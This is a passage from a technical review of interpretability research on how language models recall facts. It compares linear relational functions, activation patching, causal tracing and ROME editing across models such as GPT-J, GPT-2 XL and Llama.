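Experiments also show that attributes can be harder to read linearly from a vector that identifies the entity better. Morand and colleagues fitted a linear function to 50 pairs of landmarks and countries, and it produced the exact country name for 74% of the test landmarks. They then tried vectors from which the landmark's name is easier to recover, made either by averaging the states of all its tokens or by passing the state through a trained linear layer. The country was harder to read from both kinds of vector.

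### Company chief executives

The relation between a company and its chief executive is the clearest case of attributes that can be extracted but not read linearly. In GPT-J, patching extracts 47.8% of these attributes. Hernandez and colleagues used a different measure, faithfulness, and found that no linear method they tried exceeded 6% at any layer for the same relation and model, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies.

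| | Linear functions | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Result for company CEO | At most 6% | 47.8% |
| What counts as a success | The top token matches the first token of the model's own answer | The name appears anywhere in 20 generated tokens |
| Number of attempts | One per state | One for each of 28 target layers |
| Treatment of source layers | No layer did better than 6% | Average over all layers |
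| Text around the subject | A list of example facts | A short passage from Wikipedia |

Matching only a first token should favour the linear functions, and averaging over layers puts patching at a disadvantage, but the 28 attempts favour patching considerably. It is therefore safer to compare relations within each method. For a country's capital, the linear function of Hernandez and colleagues reached 84% faithfulness, and patching extracted 61.6%. For chief executives, the linear method's score falls almost to zero, while patching's falls by less than 14 points. A generous scoring rule can raise patching's scores, but it doesn't easily explain why patching still works on the relation where linear functions almost entirely fail.

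One explanation is that the state only identifies the company and the upper layers look up the executive. Another is that the state holds the executive's name in a form no linear function can read. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, so that it relies on a procedure spread over several layers. Patching succeeds under either explanation, so it cannot distinguish between them.

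### The same answers from different storage

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that small models can give the same answers with very different internals. They trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations each, pairing subjects and attributes at random. In one version, the subject embeddings could change during training. In the other, the embeddings stayed frozen at random values, so the rest of the network had to store the facts.

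Both versions learned every fact, though with 16 relations the frozen one needed vectors of at least 512 numbers instead of 128. Linear functions read the attributes almost perfectly from the trained embeddings but did no better than chance on the frozen ones. In the trained version, each embedding was roughly a sum of vectors for the subject's attributes, and the MLP block selected the one matching the relation in the question. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues wrote a new set of random facts into the embeddings and left the MLP block unchanged. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training.

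Patching cannot distinguish these two models, because inserting a subject's embedding at the start of a run amounts to typing the subject, and both models then answer correctly. In the trained version, the state already contains the attribute in the strongest sense, while in the frozen version the state is an arbitrary label and the weights supply the attribute.

Large pretrained models seem to lie in between. For five of them, Ravfogel and colleagues trained an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) for each relation, mapping the subject's state to the output vector for the attribute's first token. They tested the functions on unseen subjects and scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct token ranks first, one half when it ranks second, and so on. For facts about people, the average was 0.44 at the embedding and 0.69 at the best layer,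 which was typically 50 to 80% of the way through the network. The embedding score is fairly high, perhaps because a surname often hints at nationality or language.

The researchers repeated the test on three of the models, using facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model knows. The function ranked the correct token first for 53 to 55% of these facts, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This is good evidence that attributes are linearly readable in the middle layers, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They did not show, as they had for the small models, that the large ones answer questions by reading these directions.

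### Why some relations are linear

Linear readability varies widely between relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father in OLMo-3-7B, a model with open training data. They asked whether they could predict such differences without looking at the relation.

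Their entity lens uses the same kind of derivative as a linear relational embedding, but takes it on the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", averaged over other subjects of the same type. Applied to a country's state, it estimates what the model is likely to write about that country when the prompt doesn't ask for a specific attribute. For each of 28 relations, they measured how highly the lens ranked the model's answer. Across relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that linear readability depends largely on how prominent the attribute is in the subject's state.

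The result is weaker elsewhere. In GPT-J the correlation was 0.43, and the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness slightly better. The logit lens was also ahead in two of the other six models, clearly in Qwen3 8B and by a tiny margin in Mistral 7B. The entity lens is least reliable for relations with very many or very few distinct answers. It overestimated faithfulness for chief executives, fathers and mothers, which have hundreds of possible answers with hardly any repeats. It underestimated faithfulness for relations with few distinct answers, where a function can match the model without extracting much from the state. For universities, for example, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

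Training data is another influence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that linear representations of a relation form more readily when its subjects and attributes often occur together in the training text. In Rohweder and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-3-7B, co-occurrence correlated with faithfulness at 0.46, well below the correlation for the entity lens.

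There is also some doubt about what the linear functions read. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's function to the subjects of every other relation and found that the functions extract broad properties shared by several relations. For example, the functions that find a capital city's country and a food's country both extract something like "country of". Rohweder and colleagues saw a similar overlap. For 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, they combined the constant from the capital function with the subject-dependent part of the largest-city function. The hybrid produced the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital function, while the constant alone produced none. The subject-dependent part seems to supply what the model associates with the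 country in general, and the constant steers the answer toward capitals. If so, even a successful linear reading of "Paris" may depend as much on identifying France as on a stored capital.

A linear function also returns an output when the hidden state does not contain the attribute. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on invented subjects across 15 relations. The models were more likely to make up an attribute when the relation was more linear, though the study did not establish a cause. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues returned a fragment of "whistleblower" for a real person, the actor Rolf Thommessen, apparently because the model associated the surname with a law firm that works on whistleblowing. Patching such a state into a prompt could produce a fluent, specific answer about the wrong subject.

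*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) defines a stricter test than faithfulness, in which a linear classifier must use the subject's state to reproduce the model's entire probability distribution over a set of answers. This is much harder than matching the model's top token.

### Whether the model used the attribute

None of these tests shows that the model used the attribute while it processed the source text. Hernandez and colleagues came closest with an experiment that runs their linear function backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The researchers calculated what change to the state for Miles Davis should move the answer to "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens:

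$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are the final states that lead to "trumpet" and "guitar". The experiments used an approximate inverse, which ignores directions that are mostly noise. Such edits changed the model's top answer to the intended one about 81% of the time, averaged over relations, with the layer chosen to suit each relation.

The directions that the linear function reads therefore influence the answer when the prompt asks for that relation. But the edit may not isolate the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited vector as an approximation of the other subject's state, so the edit might work by making the upper layers process Miles Davis more like Cat Stevens in general, rather than by changing only his instrument. The edit also doesn't show that the model uses the instrument in a sentence unrelated to instruments.

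The same researchers also produced cases where an attribute was readable from the hidden state but the model gave a different answer. They gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the statement a third time. The model's top answer was correct for 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When they applied the linear function to the state at the last mention of the subject, the function's top answer was correct for 54%. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%.

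Patching the hidden state for "England" into a fresh prompt might well produce "London". This would show that the model could compute the capital from that state, but not that "London" had influenced the model's original reply. To test that, a researcher would have to change states in the original run and see whether its output changes.

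## Where causal tracing says facts are recalled

Causal tracing corrupts the subject's name in a prompt, then tests which of the original hidden states recover the model's answer when restored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name. If so, the hidden state at that token would only identify the subject before those layers and would contain many of its attributes after them.

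### Damaging the subject and restoring one state

One of their example prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

Causal tracing uses the three runs of activation patching. After the clean run, the researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens only, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. She then repeats the noisy run for every combination of token and layer, each time restoring that one hidden state from the clean run.

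The drop from the clean run to the corrupted run is the total effect. Dividing a state's indirect effect by it gives the share of the lost probability that the state recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The right answer's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring the single state after layer 15 at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. The paper's appendix implies a smaller gain of about 6.5 points for the same state, but that number is identical to the one for MLP blocks and may be a copying error. When they picked the best layer separately for each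 fact, restoring one state at that token recovered about 60% of the loss.

Besides the peak at the subject's name, which was the new finding, the grid of effects has a second peak in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This second peak is unsurprising, because the model computes its prediction from the final state at that position, so restoring that state must bring the answer back.

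An earlier token in the name sometimes matters more than the last one. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, restoring the states at "Windows" recovered the answer, but restoring those at the last words of the name did not. Restoring the states at "Electric" likewise did little to recover the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters. A relational template that receives only the last token's state may therefore miss the state the model used in the original run.

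### What the middle layers add

A hidden state sums the updates of all the layers so far, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't show which blocks were responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately, instead of whole states. Restoring any single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, around layer 32. Because ten layers are a fifth of the network, this result can't locate recall much more precisely than "middle layers".

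Another of their experiments helps show whether a state contains an attribute or only identifies the subject. They restored a clean state at the last subject token, but froze the outputs of the later MLP blocks at that token to their values from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect on the answer, while states from higher layers kept nearly all of it. This means a low-layer state affects the answer through the MLP blocks above it, whereas a higher-layer state doesn't depend on the blocks above it, presumably because it already includes what the MLP blocks add. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers.

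This is better evidence than a successful patch into a template, where the MLP blocks above the patch can supply the fact. It still doesn't prove that those blocks added "Seattle". They might have added information that identified the Space Needle more clearly, which attention heads higher up then used to produce the city.

An MLP block can also affect an answer without storing the fact. In the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, a block selected attributes by relation. Such selection is unlikely to explain the Space Needle result, because the relation comes after the name and so cannot influence a block at "Needle".

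Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, although attention in the first layers at the subject's last token played a more visible part there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the tracing on four models, including some masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four have the same two peaks, with MLP blocks dominating at the subject's last token and attention at the answer position. The peak at the subject is weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests they spread recall over more of the network.

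### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Causal tracing identifies a state that matters but not how the answer gets from that state to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each. They describe three stages:

1. Early MLP blocks enrich the state at the subject's last token with many attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt.
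3. Attention at the last position extracts the attribute that matches the relation from the subject's state.

Geva and colleagues tested the order of these stages by preventing the last position, such as "by" in "Beats Music is owned by", from attending to chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45%, and this drop came from earlier layers. Information about the relation reached the last position before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt. One weakness of the method is that information may have moved to a neighbouring token before the blocked layers and reached the last position from there.

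To test for enrichment, they collected uncommon words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, applied the logit lens to the subject's state, and measured what share of its 50 highest-scoring tokens were on that list. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's token embeddings. Cancelling ten early MLP updates at the subject's last token cut the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%. Part of the rise across layers could come from the lens, which is least reliable in low layers, but that would not explain why MLP updates matter so much more than attention updates.

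In this account, as in Meng and colleagues', MLP blocks at the subject's last token are important, but the process starts earlier in the network and attention plays a larger part in producing the answer. Geva and colleagues applied the lens to each attention update at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention figure to 30.2%.

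The answer was usually not at the top of the subject's own state. Each time an attention update had the answer as its top token, Geva and colleagues looked up the rank of the same token in the subject's state, and the average rank was 999.5. In a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is still within the top 2%, so the state does favour the attribute over most words. But it favours hundreds of other tokens more, and the model has to use the relation to single out the right one. (An average can also hide a wide spread, since a few answers with very low positions would be enough to produce this figure.)

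The attention heads can supply the attribute as well as copy it. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights map one of the subject's tokens to the attribute. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45. So a model can add knowledge about the subject even at the third stage, and the same heads run when a researcher patches a state into a template.

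Geva and colleagues also tested whether extraction needs the enriched state. They took the subject's states from the embedding and from layers 1, 5, 10 and 20, and supplied them to attention in later layers in place of the normal ones. The share of prompts with an extraction fell by up to 50%. Template patching from early layers can still be highly accurate because a state inserted after layer 5 of a template passes through every MLP block above, and those blocks can enrich it. In the test by Geva and colleagues, attention in layer 30 might receive the state from layer 5 with no further processing. Both results are what one would expect if an early state identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the attribute in a form that attention can use.

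Both accounts assume that a subject and a relation determine one answer, although many facts change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) identifies, in four models, two parallel routes by which a time specified in the prompt affects the answer. In one, the last position attends directly to the time expression, and MLP blocks in the upper layers use this information to favour the attribute that was correct at that time. Those blocks are more like the selector in the small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues than a store of facts. A template such as "The chief executive of x" doesn't specify a date, so the answer depends on which of several executives the inserted state and the model's weights favour.

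### Tracing and editing

Meng and colleagues treated editing as a test of their account. If a middle-layer MLP block stores facts, then a change to its weights should be able to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such block as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key $k_*$ represents the subject at its last token, and the researcher optimises a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new attribute. ROME then replaces $W$ with

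$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that the block receives on ordinary text and keeps the change to other memories small. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after.

This success is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. The formula does not require $W k_*$ to have contained the old attribute. The update forces a new output for that key regardless of what the block did before, and the new output may be strong enough to override what other layers add.

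*Does Localization Inform Editing?* supports this with experiments on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, it compares the tracing effect with the success of an edit at that layer. For many facts the tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT work well. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

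These percentages probably exaggerate the failure of tracing. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also holds where editing is harder. The paper covers four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it and replacing it with a false one. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The relationship was clearest in a task that copies the conditions of tracing, where the edited model must give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

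The finding undermines using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, and citing a successful edit as confirmation that the fact was stored there. It doesn't undermine the measurement itself, because restoring the state at the last subject token did bring "Seattle" back, whether or not the layers around it are the best ones to edit. Template patching needs the same caution, because editing may not work at a layer where extraction accuracy is high.

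### When the model stops using the subject's state

Later experiments follow the answer from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) used pairs of prompts with the same relation but different subjects, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". It copied one state from the Japan run into the France run and checked whether the answer changed to "Tokyo". The test used 83 such cases and four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. Some prompts were about facts, such as capitals and official languages, and others were about word forms, such as plurals and past tenses.

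| Position of the copied state | Early and middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's token | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| The last token of the prompt | About 2.4% | 88–97% |

The switch came between layers 18 and 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. Agarwal concludes that the model has the information about the subject early but routes it to the last position late.

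Successful patches at early layers don't show when the model computes the capital, because copying the embedding of "Japan" over that of "France" amounts to typing "Japan". Failed patches at late layers are more informative. By about layer 20 in the smaller Llama model, the last position has already received the relevant information from the subject's token, so changing that token's state no longer affects the answer. A state from a still higher layer might yield the capital when patched into a template, even though the original run had stopped using it.

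Two of the paper's controls belong to other experiments, though they are easy to misread as controls for this comparison. The wrong-entity control is for a test of how the relation moves. Agarwal first copied the last-token state from "The official language of France is" into "The capital of France is" and counted how often the model answered "French". The relation began to determine the answer at layers 6 to 16, depending on the model, and the subject 10 to 16 layers later, which supports the order that Geva and colleagues found. For the control, he copied the state from a prompt about Japan's language. At the best layer for each model, the answer was "French" in 79 to 86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%, so the copied state carried the relation rather than a finished answer.

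Agarwal ran the noise control in a test where the prompts differed in both subject and relation. Random vectors almost never produced either of the answers he counted (at most 0.8% of cases). In the same test, copying states from unrelated prompts into the last position at late layers changed the answer in 92 to 97% of cases. The last token's high success rate in the table's late column is therefore unsurprising, since almost any state from another prompt changes the answer there.

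### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recall in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) is more complicated than the simplest reading of causal tracing, in which the model recalls each fact at one place in the network. They used 2,000 prompts for each model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

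They first looked for the point where the subject needs no more processing. They copied the subject's states after a given layer into all the layers above, so that those layers could not change them, and found the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average this was layer 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen. That is earlier than the peak Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, even relative to network depth. This may be because the relation precedes the subject in most of these prompts. The model can then combine "mother tongue" with "Merkel" while it processes her name, so it needs to compute only one attribute.

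Next they searched for a smaller set of layers that was sufficient to recall the fact. They passed Merkel's embeddings through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers the states of another subject, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the layers they had used were sufficient. The sets they found usually had several layers, and 33.1% of those in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen skipped at least one layer between their first and last. When they continued the search into higher layers, they found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and layer 18.06 in Qwen.

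This redundancy limits what an experiment on one location can show. If restoring a state brings the answer back, restoring other states might have done so too, and if removing a layer does no harm, another layer may have taken over. Hochman and colleagues suggest that redundancy could also explain why tracing and editing disagree. On their view, an edit works because it changes a step that the subject's representation has to pass through, which need not be where the model stored the fact. They ran no edits to test this. It is also unclear whether a model uses the alternative layers in an ordinary run. The point where those layers end also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped feeding the skipped layers another subject's states, the average end point in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73.

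In another experiment, they gave the upper layers the subject's states from the point where processing was complete, but replaced all the earlier states with those of the other subject. Llama then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the facts, and Qwen for 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens must also have relied on the subject's states from lower layers. A template patch copies only one state, so it can fail to extract an attribute that the model recalls in the original prompt.

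Hochman and colleagues also used a Patchscope that prompts the model to write out a subject's name from the state of the subject's last token. It recovered the full name at one or more of the main set of layers for only 12.9% of subjects in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They conclude that a model can retrieve an attribute without forming a state from which the method can read the subject's identity. But the low figures may partly reflect the prompt, since Morand and colleagues recovered far more names from other models with a trained prompt vector. And since the model answered "German" for Merkel and "English" for Gates, its states must have distinguished the two in some way.

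### Two different questions

Causal tracing fits into the framework of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, but its results depend on how the model answers the original prompt, whereas the results of template patching depend on what the model can extract from a single vector.

Neither method alone separates a state that contains an attribute from one that only identifies the subject, because the layers above the patch keep running in both methods. Meng and colleagues came closer to separating them by freezing the later MLP blocks. A researcher using a template could likewise freeze the MLP outputs in the layers above the patch, at the placeholder position, and check whether "Paris" still appears. This test would not be conclusive, because attention heads could still supply the fact from their own weights.

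| | Causal tracing | Template patching |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which states bring back the model's answer to the original prompt? | What can the model produce from one state in a new prompt? |
| Text in the second run | The original prompt, with noise on the subject | A relation in words and a placeholder |
| Other information about the subject | Whatever survives the noise, and clues elsewhere in the prompt | None, if the template is neutral |
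| Measure | Rise in the probability of the original answer | Whether the attribute appears in the generated text |
| Meaning of a success | The state is enough to restore some or all of the lost answer | The state and the layers above it are enough to produce the attribute |
| Meaning of a failure | Restoring this state alone does not help, though the model may use it together with others | The state may lack the information, or the patch may have disrupted it |
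| Question left open | Whether the fact can be edited at that layer | Whether the model used the attribute in the source text |

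## The layers at which extraction succeeds

In the patching test on GPT-J, attributes could be extracted well from early-layer hidden states, which is surprising if the model recalls facts about a subject in its middle layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the accuracy of patching and the probe at each source layer for each relation. Patching was consistently more accurate in the early layers and at least as accurate in the middle ones. Nearly all the cases in which the probe was more accurate came from the late layers, where patching's accuracy falls.

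These curves can't show when recall happens, because each point counts a success at any target layer. A high score for source layer 3 might come entirely from target layers near the bottom of the network, where the reading model still has nearly all its layers to run.

### Reading the grid

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also drew a heatmap for each relation, showing the success rate for each pair of source and target layers. Success is highest when both layers are early or in the middle, and it drops when either layer is late.

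The choice of cell determines how much processing the state receives. In GPT-J, with its 28 layers, a state taken after layer $\ell$ and inserted after layer $\ell^*$ passes through

$$\ell + (28 - \ell^*)$$

layers in total. If the two layers are the same, the total is 28, as in an ordinary run. If the target layer is higher than the source layer, the state skips the layers in between, and if it is lower, the state goes through them twice.

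Suppose GPT-J recalls facts in layers 5 to 14. This range is roughly in line with causal tracing, though the real one probably varies between facts. Four cells, one from each quarter of the grid, then differ in where the recall layers process the state.

| Source layer | Target layer | Layers in total | Where layers 5–14 process the state | What a correct answer would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
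| 3 | 3 | 28 | In the target run only | The state identifies the subject |
| 18 | 3 | 43 | In both runs | The state identifies the subject or contains the attribute |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | In neither run | The attribute was available by layer 3, or the top ten layers can supply it |
| 18 | 18 | 28 | In the source run only | The state contains the attribute, or the top ten layers can supply it |

The cell where the source and target layers are both 3 is in the successful quarter. Its success is consistent with middle-layer recall, because the model can still look up the capital of France in layers 5 to 14 of the target run.

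A single cell can't show that recall had already happened in the source run. To show that, we would have to compare source layers 3 and 18 at target layer 18. Both patches go into the same template at the same layer, with the same ten layers above them, so the only difference is that the second state has been through layers 4 to 18 of the source run. If the later state yields "Paris" and the earlier one doesn't, layers 4 to 18 added something that the top ten layers needed and could not produce themselves. For a name with several tokens, they might only have added the identity of the subject, so the comparison is clearest for single-token subjects such as "France".

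The comparison could also be made relation by relation. Rohweder and colleagues found that linear functions read capitals from the subject's state far more reliably than they read fathers. If that is because capitals are already in the state by the middle layers, patching into layer 18 should succeed more often for capitals than for fathers. That result would support the reading of the grid given here, but not conclusively, because GPT-J may have learned capitals better and need fewer layers to produce them.

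The cells that could settle the question are in the part of the grid where success is low for other reasons. For example, a failure at source layer 18 and target layer 18 might mean that the attribute was missing, that ten layers were too few for the relation to take effect, or that the placeholder interfered with the output.

### Why late source layers do worse

The low success of late source states with early target layers is more surprising. With source layer 18 and target layer 3, the patched state still passes through all the layers that recall attributes, so it only has to identify the subject, not contain the attribute. When extraction fails there, the late state apparently no longer identifies the subject in a form the lower layers can use.

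Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its late layers reshape each state for that prediction. After "United States", the model may expect a word such as "Senate" or "of", and the late state at "States" would then mostly carry information about that word. They suggest that the attribute may still be in the state but be less accessible to the model's own computation.

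The next-token experiment shows that the state holds a prediction of the next word well before the end of the network. Its target prompt consisted of a few tokens that each map to themselves, followed by a placeholder, so a model continuing the pattern should write out whatever token the inserted state represents. On four models, including GPT-J, this recovered the model's eventual next token more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens from about layer 10 upward, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. The attribute could remain in the state after the prediction arrives, since a vector of 4,096 numbers has room for both.

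Ghandeharioun and colleagues also cite a result from Hernandez and colleagues, who tested their linear functions at every layer of GPT-J on the sport that an athlete plays. With prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the functions worked from layer 7 to layer 17, and then their faithfulness dropped sharply. When the prompt was a list of athletes' names, each followed directly by a sport, the model had to predict the sport from the last token of the name, and faithfulness kept improving into the late layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch", in which late layers erase information about the subject's attributes to make way for the next word.

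This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method would produce both curves even if the attribute stayed in the state. The linear function comes from the derivative of the model's final state with respect to the subject's state. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the final state is the one at "of", and the state at "Messi" can affect it only through attention in the layers above. After the last layer, no such attention remains. In the list, the subject's last token is also the last token of the prompt, so after the last layer the two states are the same vector. The derivative at that point is therefore

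$$J = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if other words follow the subject} \\ I & \text{if the subject comes last} \end{cases}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With $J = 0$, the function gives the same answer for every athlete, and with $J = I$, it reproduces the model's own prediction. Faithfulness must therefore collapse toward the top of the network in one format and approach 100% in the other, whatever the state at "Messi" contains. The fall after layer 17 may reflect only that the model has stopped reading from that position.

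This fits another result from the same paper, in which Hernandez and colleagues found that replacing a subject's whole state with a different subject's also stopped affecting the answer in the deeper layers. They remark that the drop may be a general feature of this type of intervention. Patching into a template avoids the problem, because the target run processes the inserted state regardless of what the original run did with it. So the late decline that Ghandeharioun and colleagues found needs a separate explanation.

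Probing gives the best evidence that information remains in late states. In the late layers where the probe beats patching, the probe, a linear classifier, still finds the right answer in states from which GPT-J fails to produce it. Those states must therefore still contain something that separates, for example, basketball players from tennis players. This applies only to relations on which the probe works. Geva and colleagues also used the logit lens to find many subject-related words in upper layers, which fits this view, though those words need not include the attribute in question.

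If late states still contain the information, extraction from them may work poorly because the early target layers never received vectors in that form during the model's training. Morand and colleagues provide some evidence from their work on recovering names. They always inserted the state at the bottom of the network, in place of an embedding, and trained a separate prompt vector for each source layer. Middle-layer states still gave the best results. Since the point of insertion never changed, the weaker results from late layers must come from the states themselves or from how well the bottom layers could process them. Training the prompt vectors didn't change the inserted state, so it couldn't directly correct a mismatch in format.

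An experiment could test whether late states have lost a fact or still hold it in a format the patched prompt can't use. A researcher would train a mapping from a token's state after layer 24 to the same token's state after layer 10, using ordinary text that doesn't mention the test subjects. The researcher would then apply the mapping to the late state for "France" and insert the result after layer 10 of "The largest city in x". Training would teach the mapping how the two layers' formats correspond, without using capitals or largest cities as labels.

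- If "Paris" returns, the late state still identified France, and its form was the obstacle.
- If neither a linear mapping nor a more flexible one brings it back, the information has probably gone.

To test the next-token explanation, she could compare passages where the model is confident about an unrelated next word with passages where it is unsure. If the prediction displaces information about the subject, extraction should work less well in the confident cases. Success in this experiment would still show only that the subject's identity survives, because much of the recall range comes after layer 10. To test whether the attribute itself survives, she would have to insert the converted state above that range. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also propose a more expressive mapping for late layers but leave it to future work.

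### Late target layers and the placeholder

Even when the inserted state is a good one, late target layers increase placeholder contamination, the interference from the ordinary state of "x" that remains below the patch. With a target layer of 3, the tokens generated later attend to the ordinary state in 3 layers and the patched state in 25. With a target layer of 20, they attend to the ordinary state in 20 layers and the patched state in 8.

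Ghandeharioun and colleagues found their clearest examples with prompts that ask for a description of a person. They inserted the hidden state for "Paris Hilton" into Vicuna 13B at the same layer it came from. With the state from layer 5 or 6, the model generated "Socialite and television personality". With the state from layer 7, it generated "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and with the state from layer 10, "x is a placeholder".

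Because the source and target layers rose together, this experiment alone doesn't show which of them caused the failure, but the generated text suggests that the target layer contributed. If the state had merely lost Paris Hilton's identity, the model would more likely have given a vague or mistaken description of a person. Instead, it described the letter "x" in the prompt. For James Bond, the output from layer 10 was "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series", so both the inserted state and the "x" were evidently influencing the text.

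Contamination varies between names and models. Vicuna's description of Queen Victoria stayed correct up to layer 10, the last one tested, and none of the six names that the paper prints for Pythia 12B shows contamination. Across 400 entities, the similarity between Vicuna's descriptions and those on Wikipedia rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cautiously attribute the decline to contamination.

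They give the same explanation for the late-target part of the GPT-J grid, but here they infer it from the pattern, with no printed outputs to support it. At least two other problems get worse as the target layer rises. The state skips more of the recall layers, unless it already passed through them in the source run, and information about the relation has fewer layers in which to reach the patched position.

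Blocking attention should isolate the effect of contamination. This would mean stopping every generated token from attending to "x" in layers 1 to $\ell^*$, so that the patched state is the only version of "x" available to them. If accuracy at late target layers then recovered, contamination was the cause, and if it stayed low, the cause was the missing layers. In templates that end with the placeholder, a simpler check would be to score only the first generated token, since contamination affects only later tokens. However, this would miss every answer that begins with "is".

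Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest patching several layers or tokens at once, and ask whether a different placeholder would help. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) offers indirect evidence on the placeholder. It inserts a vector that stands in for a longer prompt and compares several placeholder tokens, including an inverted question mark. The choice of token made little difference as long as it was neutral and the model always split it the same way. Moving the patch further from the placeholder in either direction lowered accuracy. The small effect of token choice suggests that replacing "x" with another meaningless symbol would not help relational templates much either, though the task is different and the paper does not measure contamination.

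### Where the template puts the placeholder

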